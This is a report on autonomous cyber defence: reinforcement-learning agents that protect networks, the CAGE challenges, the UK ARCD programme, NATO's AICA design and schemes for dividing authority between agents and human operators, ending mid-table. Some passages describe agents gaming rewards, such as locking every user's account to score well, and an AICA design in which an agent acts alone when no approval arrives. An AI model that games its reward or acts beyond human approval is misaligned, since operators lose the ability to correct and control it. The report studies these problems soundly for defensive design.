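# Autonomous cyber operations: learning agents that defend networks alongside human operators

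## What autonomous cyber operations means

Autonomous cyber operations (ACO) is a field of computer security research on building software agents that can defend a network with little human supervision. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about the network, then chooses and carries out an action, such as disconnecting a machine. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions work best over time. Military research agencies, universities, defence contractors and a few technology companies do this research, and many say they want agents to work with human defenders.

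### An intrusion from the operator's side

Those human defenders are operators, who monitor and protect a network, usually from a security operations centre. They seldom have a clear picture of an attack while it is happening. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) built a small virtual office network and staged on it the kind of intrusion an operator might face. Five users work on the outer part of the network, which also contains two hosts (individual machines, such as laptops or servers) that the attacker already controls. The inner part holds a file server and some internal websites. The attacker uses one of the captured hosts to map the network and find a flaw in an internal web server that lets an outsider run commands on it. The attacker then uses the flaw to collect configuration files or scrambled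 passwords, makes the server send them to the captured host, and passes them on to a machine on the internet. Finally, the attacker deletes the temporary files and the logs.

Every step leaves traces, but a scan of some addresses or a small file moving between two office machines means little by itself. Hürten and colleagues point out that the sequence stands out when viewed as a whole but is hard to spot as isolated events. The traces are also scattered through a lot of ordinary traffic. One three-hour run of the small network produced 29,100 flows, or exchanges between two machines, which is nearly three a second. In a run with more realistic pauses between actions, 98.5% of the flows were harmless. A detector that caught every malicious flow in that run and wrongly flagged only one harmless flow in a hundred would still raise about two false alarms for every three true ones. The ratio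 gets worse on a real network, where attacks are much rarer than in a staged experiment.

Then the operator has to respond, and responding can disrupt service. Isolating a host cuts off both the attacker and the host's users from the rest of the network. Removing a suspicious program is less disruptive, but it can miss a second foothold, and if the operator has misjudged the program, it stops legitimate work. Restoring a host, which means rebuilding it from a clean copy, is more thorough but takes the host out of use in the meantime. If that host is the file server, all five users lose access to it. Waiting disrupts nothing right away but gives the attacker time to reach the next machine. The operator makes this choice repeatedly on incomplete evidence, and ACO researchers want software to share this part of the job.

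### Detection, automation and autonomy

Security teams have used machine learning for years, mostly to detect attacks. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, separates autonomy for detection (spotting and analysing attacks) from autonomy for action (responding to them), and finds that researchers had largely neglected action. Its example is HermeticWiper, a program that stops computers from starting up, which attackers released in Ukraine on the eve of the Russian invasion of February 2022. Engineers analysed it and published a way to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. The case is good evidence that fast detection is not enough to stop an attack, but weaker evidence for autonomous response, because the attackers were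 already inside the networks when the program was detected and nobody knows whether an agent would have stopped them.

A detector also only labels traffic, and its labels are sometimes doubtful. Hürten and colleagues trained a neural network to sort network flows by stage of attack. On traffic like its training data, it caught practically all of the flows in which the attacker moved between hosts or carried data out. It correctly labelled only 76.5% of the flows that gathered the files and 63% of those that cleaned up afterwards, mostly because it confused these two stages with each other. When the mix of ordinary traffic changed, its performance could collapse. A person or another program still has to decide how to respond to a flow labelled "clean-up", even though the label may be wrong.

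Many organisations already automate part of that decision with playbooks. A playbook is a fixed, human-written rule that triggers a set response to a given alert. For example, if the antivirus program reports a certain virus on a laptop, the playbook might disconnect the laptop and notify the operator. A playbook can run at machine speed with nobody watching, but it is automated rather than autonomous because its author chose the response in advance. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field from Cardiff University, calls such automation hard-coded and says that modern attacks easily get past it.

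They contrast single-step responses, which are chosen only for their immediate result, with what they call sequential decision-making, which also takes account of how an action affects later choices. If an attacker has reached the file server from a laptop, it is better to isolate the laptop before restoring the server, since otherwise the attacker can return through the laptop a few minutes later. A playbook can contain that order of actions if its author foresaw the situation, but an autonomous agent has to work it out from what it observes.

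The boundary between playbooks and learning agents is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A long playbook with many branches behaves much like a simple agent, and a trained agent that has stopped learning follows a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. They differ in where the rule comes from. A person writes the playbook, and another person can read it to see what it will do. An agent's rule comes from training and is usually a neural network whose thousands of numbers nobody can read that way, so people have to test the agent to learn how it behaves.

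### Competing definitions

*CybORG* (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network simulator on which most published autonomous cyber operations (ACO) agents train. The paper describes ACO as the "hardening and defending" of computer networks by software that makes its own decisions and acts on them, where hardening means closing weaknesses before anyone attacks. It is intended for systems that are isolated or under attack, with no skilled operator on site or able to connect remotely. The purpose is defensive, but the research also includes attackers because how well a defence works depends on how the attacker responds.

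The field takes its vocabulary from security exercises, in which a blue team defends a network and a red team attacks it. In a simulated network, the blue agent is the defender, the red agent is the attacker, and green agents stand in for ordinary users. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a set of guidelines from a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn that without simulated users a blue agent may learn to defend successfully while badly disrupting normal traffic. If the simulation has no users, the agent can stop an attack by disconnecting everything without inconveniencing anyone.

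It is less clear whether the definition includes attackers. Baillie and colleagues' abstract says ACO involves considering both blue (defending) and red (attacking) decision-making models, but the first sentence of their main text mentions only defence. The same difference appears in *CybORG*, a second paper on the simulator by Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), though its abstract refers to developing the two kinds of agent rather than considering them. Vyas and colleagues paraphrase their definition of ACO as the parallel development of red and blue agents that fight each other in a game. Vyas and colleagues themselves prefer a narrower term, automated cyber defence, in which the blue agent is the product and red agents are used to test and train it.

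Researchers disagree about how much defenders need artificial attackers. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) argue that a strong blue agent requires an intelligent red opponent, and they aim for blue agents that make better decisions than people do. They also argue that human attackers cannot supply the practice a learning agent needs, because a red-team member needs years of training and an exercise takes weeks or months to prepare and run. CSET considers the question open. An attacking agent good enough to train defenders could also attack real networks, and CSET's report recommends research into which scenarios need one, with tight controls on who gets it.

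*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting what agents do during training, gives a more recent definition. Citing Baillie and colleagues, it describes ACO as training agents to defend IT systems "with minimal supervision". It adds that the purpose is to work alongside human operators, not to replace them. This shifts the emphasis a good deal, from networks that no operator can reach to networks where an operator is present. Unlike an agent on an unreachable network, which has to cope alone, an agent working beside an operator has to show what it is doing and give up control when the operator wants it back.

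CSET held 23 interviews with officials, researchers, companies and lawyers and concluded that no agreed definition exists. People disagreed about which tasks belong to the agent, where it may operate, how far it may act on its own decisions and what is left for humans. One NATO research group pictured agents that hide on military networks and destroy enemy malware there. CSET's working definition covers systems that harden a network, detect threats, respond and recover "without direct human tasking", and that never act outside the organisation's own network. People design, test and audit such a system but do not assign it individual jobs. Most of those consulted thought that partial autonomy would have to come first.

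Policy writers often use the same phrase for attacks. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) has "autonomous cyber operations" in its subtitle and is about AI agents that find weaknesses and break into systems. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise describes AI systems carrying out multi-step attacks on real targets as progress in autonomous cyber operations. A paper on advances in ACO may therefore be about a better defender or a more dangerous attacker, depending on the literature it belongs to.

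Autonomous cyber defence (ACD) is the usual name for the defensive part of ACO, in which agents respond to attacks as well as detect them. In the rest of this report, ACO means defence, and red agents serve as training opponents and tests.

### Why people want it

Researchers repeatedly give much the same reasons for autonomous cyber defence: attacks move too fast for people, there are too many alerts, and there are too few trained staff. The speed of attacks has become a more pressing problem. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The post reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had adopted software originally meant for testing one's own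 defences, in which AI agents run the attack. Compared with human attackers who lack such tools, these agents work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The NCSC did not conclude from this that everyone needs an autonomous defender. None of the weaknesses was new, the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon thought ideas about autonomous defence were too immature to rely on. The agency does want autonomous defence eventually.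 In July, according to Futurescot, it set out a vision in which red agents look for weaknesses in a system and blue agents detect and contain breaches at machine speed. The November account therefore makes a strong case for fixing known weaknesses quickly and a longer-term case for learned defenders.

Some systems need a response faster than a person can approve it. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, before the failure spreads, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. But a fixed rule can act that fast too, and grids have long had protective devices that do. The need for speed therefore justifies automation, but it justifies autonomy only where the right response depends on circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. CSET similarly cautions that agents may be unnecessary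 where speed is not the limit or existing defences work.

Software can keep checking network flows however many alerts they produce, but an agent that acts on false alarms will disrupt a network as quickly as it would have protected it. What the agent may do without approval therefore has to be decided separately.

Vyas and colleagues describe a growing shortage of skilled people as homes and industry connect more devices. Standen and colleagues add that experts cannot cover every network and location, and that some networks are out of reach because communications are unreliable or the attacker has cut them. These unreachable networks seem the most persuasive case for autonomy, because an agent there only has to be better than having no defender, not better than skilled people with good tools in a busy operations centre. The benefits are still mostly hoped for, since CSET found no such system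 in operational use when it surveyed the field.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Supervised learning, the usual way to train a neural network, uses thousands of examples labelled with the right answers. For cyber defence, each example would pair a situation with the best response, and Baillie and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect such examples and keep them current while attackers change their methods. Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need labelled answers. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward in total. Some groups now build defenders on large language models instead. Hicks and colleagues favour RL because it does not rely on prior human knowledge, and attackers often exploit the assumptions that people made when they designed a system. That advantage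 is limited, since people still write the reward, the list of actions and usually the simulator.

In a simple example, a blue agent guards a single server for three steps. The *state* of the server is either clean or compromised, and the agent cannot see which. At each step it receives an *observation*, which is whether the detector has raised an alert. The agent has two *actions*, to wait or to restore the server. The rewards, taken from an illustration by Hicks and colleagues, are −2 when the server is compromised, −1 for restoring it, and +0.1 for leaving it alone. No new attack arrives during the three steps, which keeps the arithmetic short.

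Waiting on a compromised server therefore earns −2 + 0.1 = −1.9 per step. Restoring it costs 1 once, and after that each step of waiting earns 0.1. The agent's aim is to make the *discounted return* as large as possible, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, restoring at once and then waiting twice gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1, or about −0.83.

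Whether that plan is good depends on how far the agent can trust an alert. Suppose 5% of such servers are compromised at the start, and at each step the detector independently raises an alert on 80% of compromised servers and 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 servers, 40 of the 50 compromised ones would trigger an alert at the first step, and so would 95 of the 950 clean ones. After one alert, the chance that a server is compromised is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%.

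| Plan after a first alert | Return if compromised | Return if clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all three steps | −5.15 | +0.27 | −1.33 |
| Restore at once, then wait | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Wait one step, then restore only if a second alert comes | −3.21 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

So restoring is better than doing nothing, even though the alert is probably false. Waiting for a second alert is just as good as restoring at once, because the damage from one more step of compromise happens to cancel the gain from better evidence. A rule such as "restore after the first alert" is a *policy*, usually written π, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. If the penalty for restoring doubles to −2 and the attack stays the same, restoring at once has an expected return of −1.83, and waiting for a second alert, at −1.11, becomes the better policy.

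An RL agent learns its policy without doing this arithmetic or being given the 5%, 80% and 10% figures. It plays through many episodes, each a complete run of attack and defence, and adjusts its policy according to the returns it receives. It trains in a simulator so that it doesn't make its mistakes on a network that people depend on.

Researchers model this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), defined by the seven items (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ).

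| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of possible states | Clean, compromised |
| A | The set of actions | Wait, restore |
| P(s′ ∣ s, a) | The probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s | Restoring always leads to clean; waiting changes nothing |
| R | The possible rewards | Combinations of −2, −1 and +0.1 |
| Ω | The set of possible observations | Alert, no alert |
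| O(o ∣ s, a) | The probability of observation o, given the state and the action | An alert on 80% of compromised and 10% of clean servers |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only observations (Ω), never the underlying state (S). Past observations therefore matter to the agent, since two alerts in a row mean more than one. Designers can summarise recent events in the observation or give the agent a memory, as Standen and colleagues did with the first agent they trained.

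Real networks complicate every item on the list. Twenty hosts that can each be clean or compromised have more than a million possible states. The disk of a single workstation can hold a terabyte of relevant detail, but the agent may receive only one bit, indicating whether a compromise was detected. The red and green agents count as part of the environment, so their behaviour is part of P. When an attacker changes tactics, P changes too, and the policy that was best before may now perform poorly. Hicks and colleagues think the main difficulty is turning a particular defence problem into a task of this form, rather than the learning algorithms, and that cyber defence, unlike chess, does not come as one ready-made task.

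## Choosing the task: where reinforcement-learning agents are used

Researchers have trained RL agents for very different security tasks. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep RL (RL in which the policy is a neural network) to security. Fifteen papers trained agents to detect intrusions, and another fifteen trained them to disguise malware and other inputs so that detectors miss them. Six were about penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Only seven were about defending a network. The review left out systems with several learning agents, so it undercounts network defence, where some of the best-known projects use teams of agents.

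### Responding to intrusions and placing decoys

Hicks and colleagues observe that most simulators for network defence use roughly the same task, in which a blue agent protects a group of hosts from one or more attackers that follow a fixed strategy. The first two CAGE challenges, public competitions for defending agents, set this task on a small office network, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the larger fourth challenge, from 2024, which has five blue agents. Four of them guard one section of 16 hosts each, and the fifth guards three such sections. For every host, an agent sees whether the detector has reported a malicious program and whether it has reported a malicious connection, though either report can be wrong.

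The agent can look more closely at a host (two time steps), remove the attacker's programs (three steps) or restore the host (five steps). It can also block traffic from another part of the network. It cannot start a new action until the last one finishes, so an unnecessary restore prevents it from doing anything else for five steps, while the attacker may be moving elsewhere.

Another option, which takes two steps, is to place a decoy, a fake service that alerts the defender when an attacker finds or attacks it. A decoy does nothing until an attacker reaches it, so the agent has to act early for a benefit that may come much later. RL can learn delayed benefits of this kind, but other methods can also place decoys. Under the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, designed a decoy-placing agent that uses optimisation, a direct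 search for the best arrangement on a given network map. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* attributes this choice to the fact that the algorithm, unlike an RL agent, needs no retraining for a new network or attack. The summary includes no score, so it is hard to tell how much protection the method gives.

Retraining is a serious problem for ordinary RL agents. Dudman and Bull explain that the agent's neural network usually has inputs for each host and an output for each action on each host, so adding one laptop changes the size of the neural network and the old policy no longer fits. Their agent instead chooses among five general instructions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary code identifies that host. In the simulator, it defended as well as a standard agent and used its actions more efficiently. Work on office networks has since moved beyond simulators. *A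 Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests agents on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines running real operating systems.

### Reconfiguring the network

In a software-defined network, a central program called a controller tells the switches which traffic to carry. An agent that could change the controller's rules could cut off an attacker, or route traffic around a damaged section, without changing anything on the hosts. This is difficult because there are so many possible rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firewall, which filters traffic by similar rules. The agent has to choose whether to create or delete a rule, whether the rule allows or denies traffic, and which source, destination, protocol and port it applies to. With only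 ten hosts, three protocols and ten ports, that makes 2 × 2 × 10 × 9 × 3 × 10 = 10,800 possible actions. With twenty hosts, it makes 45,600.

The agent could choose each part of the rule separately, which needs only a few dozen outputs, but many of the combinations would be meaningless, such as deleting a rule that does not exist. Palmer and colleagues also describe agents that give an administrator a short list of rules to choose from.

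In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tried a much smaller version on a simulated network of ten machines. Their defender could block or allow a type of traffic, stop or start a service, or rebuild a machine, and it lost if less than 60% of the network stayed available. It learned to stay within that limit, but it had a complete and correct list of the infected machines, which no real defender has, so the result is weak evidence about live networks. In late 2024 Riskaware, a British software company, was still working on an ARCD agent meant to restore a network while keeping its healthy traffic moving.

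### Keeping drone communications running: CAGE 3

The third CAGE challenge replaced the office with 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground after a disaster. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes the full set-up. Every drone left the factory with malware hidden in its built-in software, and nobody can remove it or replace the drones in time. At each step there is a 5% chance that the malware activates on a random drone. It then removes the blue agent and may infect neighbouring drones, flood the network with traffic, or block or intercept messages.

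One blue agent runs on each drone. It sees its drone's alerts and list of blocked drones, and the positions of neighbours within radio range. Its 56 actions are to do nothing, to remove an intruder with limited privileges from its own drone, and to retake, block or unblock any of the 18 drones. Retaking a drone works 75% of the time and uses up bandwidth that the drones also use to send messages. Every drone tries to send one message per step for 500 steps, and each failure lowers the score by one point, so the worst possible score is −9,000.

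In the best hand-written defence, each healthy drone broadcast its identity number at every step. When a drone stopped broadcasting, its neighbours assumed that the malware had taken it. They blocked it, tried to retake it, unblocked it, and passed the warning on.

| Defence | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No malware present | −355.3 |
| 7 hand-written agents and 11 learning agents | −1,487.9 |
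| 18 hand-written agents | −1,577.7 |
| 18 learning agents that exchange messages | −6,745.3 |
| 18 learning agents without messages | −7,617.8 |
| No defence | −8,292.1 |

The learning agents did badly partly because they observed only the present step, so they could not detect that a neighbour had just gone quiet. When the team added a running estimate of which neighbours needed repair, the score of the agents without messages rose from −7,617.8 to −6,884.4, still far below that of the hand-written rules. Starting with one learning agent among 17 hand-written ones and gradually increasing the number of learning agents produced a larger improvement. Performance declined once more than 14 of the 18 were learning agents.

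The mixed team beat the rules by about 90 points, or 6%, which over 1,000 episodes is probably not due to chance. But the learning agents' repair estimates came from the hand-written messages, so CAGE 3 is better evidence for adding learning to a good set of rules than for replacing the rules. All of this evidence comes from a simulator.

### Playing the attacker

Red agents can look for weaknesses in a network or serve as opponents for blue agents in training. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li and colleagues started a red agent on one office computer with 16 attack techniques from a real testing tool. The agent saw only what it had collected, such as passwords and the addresses of other machines. It lost one point for each action and gained 100 for reaching the server that controls every account in the organisation.

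Researchers recorded attacks on an emulated network, built from virtual machines running real software, and generated a fast simulator from the recordings. This cut training from days or weeks to less than an hour. They then checked the trained agent on the emulated network. But the agent could fail if it discovered the hosts in a different order than in training, even when the same route to the server was still open.

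Kunz and colleagues trained red and blue agents together and found that the blue agent became better at stopping sophisticated attackers than one trained alone. The blue agent receives the negative of whatever the attacker has just earned, so it scores well against an incompetent attacker without doing anything useful, and its training partner has to be good enough to expose its mistakes.

For ARCD, researchers at the defence company BAE Systems froze the policy of the defender that won the second CAGE challenge and trained new attackers to beat it. Frazer-Nash reports that this defender was "highly exploitable" because it had competed only against attackers that followed written rules. BAE then trained defenders against a growing collection of learned attackers, which made the defenders harder to exploit.

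### Protecting military platforms: the ARCD programme

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence, funded ARCD because the ministry could not add enough human defenders to keep up with the volume and complexity of attacks. The programme's long-term aim was "Full Auto" cyber defence, in which military equipment defends and repairs itself. In the shorter term, it aimed to demonstrate an autonomous response to an attack in a military setting, build skills among British suppliers, and learn where machine learning does and does not help.

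Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led the development of agents and other tools, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, built the test networks and evaluated the agents. Frazer-Nash placed more than 100 contracts worth over £20 million. Just under £10 million went to 33 projects on choosing and carrying out responses. The rest funded tools that identify attackers or critical machines, and speculative projects, including some that used quantum computers or living neurons grown from stem cells.

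The chosen platforms operate where a cyber specialist is unlikely to be present. The table shows their state in late 2024, a few months before the programme ended.

| Platform | The agents' job | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Warship control system, which runs machinery such as the engines | Contain infections and remove them | Running on Dstl's physical stand-in for the ship system |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Give "first aid": sort alerts, then contain the attack or recommend how to | Installed on the aircraft, with field trials under way |
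| Convoy of supply vehicles that follow a leader | Counter attacks on navigation and on messages between vehicles | Simulator, with a demonstration on representative computers planned |
| Tactical military network | Defend networks absent from training, partly with decoys | Trained on 60 simulated networks and tested on 20 others; moving to virtual machines |

In the ship project's simulations, several agents working together did better than one. They divided the work without being instructed to, with one concentrating on containing infections and another on removing them. They also coped when the detector missed part of the attack. The companies BMT and ADSP then worked with Dstl to install trained agents on the stand-in system, through a layer of software that Dstl wrote to reduce the differences from the simulator. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025)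 calls this a world first for a representative military industrial control system. Neither of the company's accounts gives a success rate on the hardware, so they show that the agents ran there but not that the agents defended it well.

Results elsewhere were mixed. The aircraft project grew out of an earlier trial, ARCD's first complete demonstration on physical equipment, in which an agent responded to a real attack on a small robot. Another group trained agents on a network of nine machines and moved them to a network of fifty, where they won 88.4% of episodes, although Frazer-Nash calls that figure indicative. An attempt to train agents on the symptoms of attacks instead of their causes ran into difficulties, and a method that evolved neural networks needed so much computing power that the researchers doubted it would scale. Off-the-shelf language models did well in some of the simulators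 without special training.

In its closing statement of May 2025, Frazer-Nash said that the research had produced evidence that autonomous responses are feasible and had identified the main obstacles to using them on live networks. It reported no agent in operational service. The uses closest to adoption were more modest than "Full Auto". The military's cyber range had a possible use for the simulated users and attackers, and several units were trying or planning to try tools that help human analysts understand a network. These uses were probably closer to adoption because they can be useful before anyone trusts an agent to act alone.

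### What makes a task suitable

RL is worth its added complexity only when a task involves a sequence of decisions in which each action changes the choices that follow. Containing an intrusion qualifies because isolating a laptop changes where the attacker can go next. Labelling network traffic usually does not, since calling one flow harmless has no effect on the next flow. A classifier trained on labelled examples is simpler for that task and learns more directly. McFadden and colleagues warn that the mathematical model behind RL does not hold when the next state does not depend on the present state and action. They found errors in how 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed modelled the task, and they attribute these errors partly to tasks that suit RL poorly.

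If one alert always calls for the same response, a playbook is enough. Even when decisions affect one another, good rules are hard to beat, as CAGE 3 showed. An early ARCD agent outperformed rules that its developers had written with a human analyst, but only in about half of the cases tested. A team should therefore write the best rules it can before training an agent, and use them as the baseline.

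The agent also needs a fairly small set of actions, because it has to try them many times to learn what they do. It can handle fifty-six actions but may not be able to handle tens of thousands, although a designer can often shorten the list, as Dudman and Bull did.

The goal has to be measurable, and the measure has to include the disruption that defending causes. McFadden and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a high reward by locking every user's account. Decision Lab, another ARCD contractor, built a tool that caught a less obvious failure, in which agents' average reward rose during training although they were not learning to complete the task. A team will miss this failure if it cannot define success separately from the reward.

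Finally, the team must be able to build a simulator fast enough for training and close enough to the real network. Hicks and colleagues recommend first writing down the network's layout, the assets to protect, the services that must stay up, the likely attackers and what defenders can do. They then recommend starting with a "minimum viable problem", which has fewer hosts and simpler attackers but keeps the same basic decisions. If simplifying the problem removes the reason one decision affects another, the team will learn little about the full problem from the small one.

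### A worked choice for one company

Suppose a freight company has money for one project. It could train an agent to contain intrusions on its 20-host warehouse network or to decide whether to quarantine the suspicious emails that staff report. The table scores each task from 0 (poor) to 2 (good).

| Criterion | Contain warehouse intrusions | Quarantine reported emails |
|---|---|---|
| Linked decisions | 2: isolating a host changes the attacker's next move | 0: one email has almost no bearing on the next |
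| Small set of actions | 1: four actions on each of 20 hosts, plus waiting, make 81 | 2: quarantine or release |
| Measurable goal | 1: managers must first weigh downtime against compromise | 2: analysts can confirm each answer later |
| Simulator | 1: engineers can copy the hosts but must guess how attackers behave | 2: the company can replay old emails |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

The email task is the wrong one for RL, despite its higher total score. Its decisions are separate, and the company already has old emails with known answers, so it suits a classifier. Linked decisions should be a requirement for RL, so a zero on that criterion rules a task out whatever its other scores.

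That leaves the warehouse, where the company can improve the weaker scores before it commits to training an agent. It can cut the 81 actions to five by letting ordinary code pick the host. Its managers can decide how many hours of a compromised laptop are as bad as one hour without the dispatch server. Its engineers can then write a short playbook, for example one that isolates any host with two alerts and restores it overnight, and test it against simulated attacks. If the playbook contains the attacks with acceptable downtime, the company can stop there. If attackers keep returning through hosts that the playbook left alone, the company has a good reason to train an agent.

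## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

The freight company's managers might let an agent isolate a warehouse laptop on its own but want a person to decide whether to disconnect the dispatch server. They should set these limits before training starts, because the limits determine which actions the agent has to learn. Researchers have two aims that lead to different limits. One is to support operators by having the agent take routine or urgent steps while people keep judgement and responsibility. The other is full autonomy, in which the agent can defend a system without an operator.

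### Supporting operators or doing without them

Most work on security operations centres aims to support their staff. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) propose agents that help overwhelmed defenders by automating critical steps in their work. They add that few researchers had checked whether the actions in current simulators are the right ones to automate, or whether an operations centre's policies would allow them.

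Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group argued for full autonomy. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) considers a single military vehicle, ship or drone that enemy malware has already entered. The enemy may be jamming the platform's radio, or the platform may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection, so experts elsewhere cannot help. Any crew on board probably lacks the skill or time to fight the malware, so only software on the platform can do it.

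Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, extends the argument to civilian systems such as self-driving cars and concludes that "human-based cyber-defense must be replaced". He argues that there will never be enough experts for the growing number of computerised systems, that sophisticated malware may first cut or fake the link to a remote centre, and that a hijacked car needs a response within seconds.

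These reasons support using agents when human defenders are unavailable, but not replacing those defenders altogether. A platform that loses its link needs a local defender until the link returns, and there are too few experts to watch every system. Neither reason shows that an agent defends better than a skilled team that can reach the system. Kott accepts that the agent may be less capable than a good remote centre, and he wants the two to coexist under a clear protocol for handing responsibility over and back.

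The British ARCD programme's long-term ambition was "Full Auto" defence, but Frazer-Nash also reported that several of its concepts were ready to support human defenders. Some were sensing tools that suppliers had built mainly to inform autonomous agents, but the programme found that analysts could already use them.

### How AICA would decide

The NATO group's design gives the agent five functions. The agent first observes its surroundings and identifies the state of the system. If it finds a problem, it plans possible responses and selects one that fits its goals and rules. It may then consult other agents or a command centre. Next it carries out the plan, checks the effects and adjusts. Finally, it learns from the result. When there is no time to plan, it can use simple rules that link a condition to an action.

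Kott and colleagues illustrate the design with an example in which maintenance equipment infects a parked vehicle with malware. The malware searches the vehicle's network for the battle management system, and the agent in the vehicle's control system detects the search and warns the other agents. When the malware changes a file in the battle management system, the agent there raises an alert. The agent in the radio system then blocks changes to its settings, which stops the malware from taking over a radio channel. The agents isolate their systems and begin recovery, but the maintenance team finishes the investigation and finds the malware.

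The design lets a remote controller observe, direct and modify the agent whenever communications allow. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on its own computer and under set rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might still "break" the computer it protects, and they weigh that risk against the death or destruction that an unopposed attack could cause. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a report on the group's 2017 workshop, lists how to prevent undesirable destructive actions as an open question.

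The approval process is weakest when nobody answers the agent's request. In one use case, an agent finds a suspicious application and asks command whether to delete it. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the order, carries it out and reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself, so an attacker who jams the link can remove the human from the decision. On a battlefield, letting the agent decide may still be better than doing nothing, but it makes the list of actions the agent may take when cut off more important than the list it may take with approval.

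### Four ways to divide a decision

Suppose the freight company's agent suspects that an attacker controls the dispatch server. The company could choose any of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What happens if the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends isolating the server | Nothing |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the isolation and asks for permission | Nothing |
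| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the isolation and waits two minutes | The agent isolates the server |
| Acts alone within limits | Isolates the server at once and reports it | The server stays isolated until a time limit expires |

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. It also notes that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. One way to keep both speed and control is the "action envelope" proposed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), in which an accountable person defines in advance what the agent may do at machine speed. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate, and people audit the actions afterwards. The agent needs approval for any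 other action, even if there is no time to wait for it. The AICA use case takes the opposite approach, in which silence gives the agent more freedom.

A veto is only worth something if a person can use it in time. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose measuring this with an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the agent within τ | s, t]

Here s is the agent's level of authority, t is the time, and τ is the time allowed for the override. An organisation can estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override worked and who was on call. If qualified staff could step in within two minutes in 45 of 50 daytime drills but only 10 of 50 at night, the probability is 0.9 by day and 0.2 by night. An agent that "acts unless vetoed" is then close to one that "acts alone" at night.

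### Levels of autonomy and roles for agents

Several published schemes borrow from the standard levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels for security operations centres. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues) instead defines four roles for agents, one confusingly called "Operator". *Self-Healing by design* (2026) uses three levels for systems that repair themselves, and Kang and colleagues classify an agent's authority by how serious its actions are.

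| Scheme | Least authority | In between | Most authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | 0: people do everything by hand | 1: agent advises; 2: asks before critical actions; 3: does defined tasks under supervision | 4: agent runs the work and people audit it |
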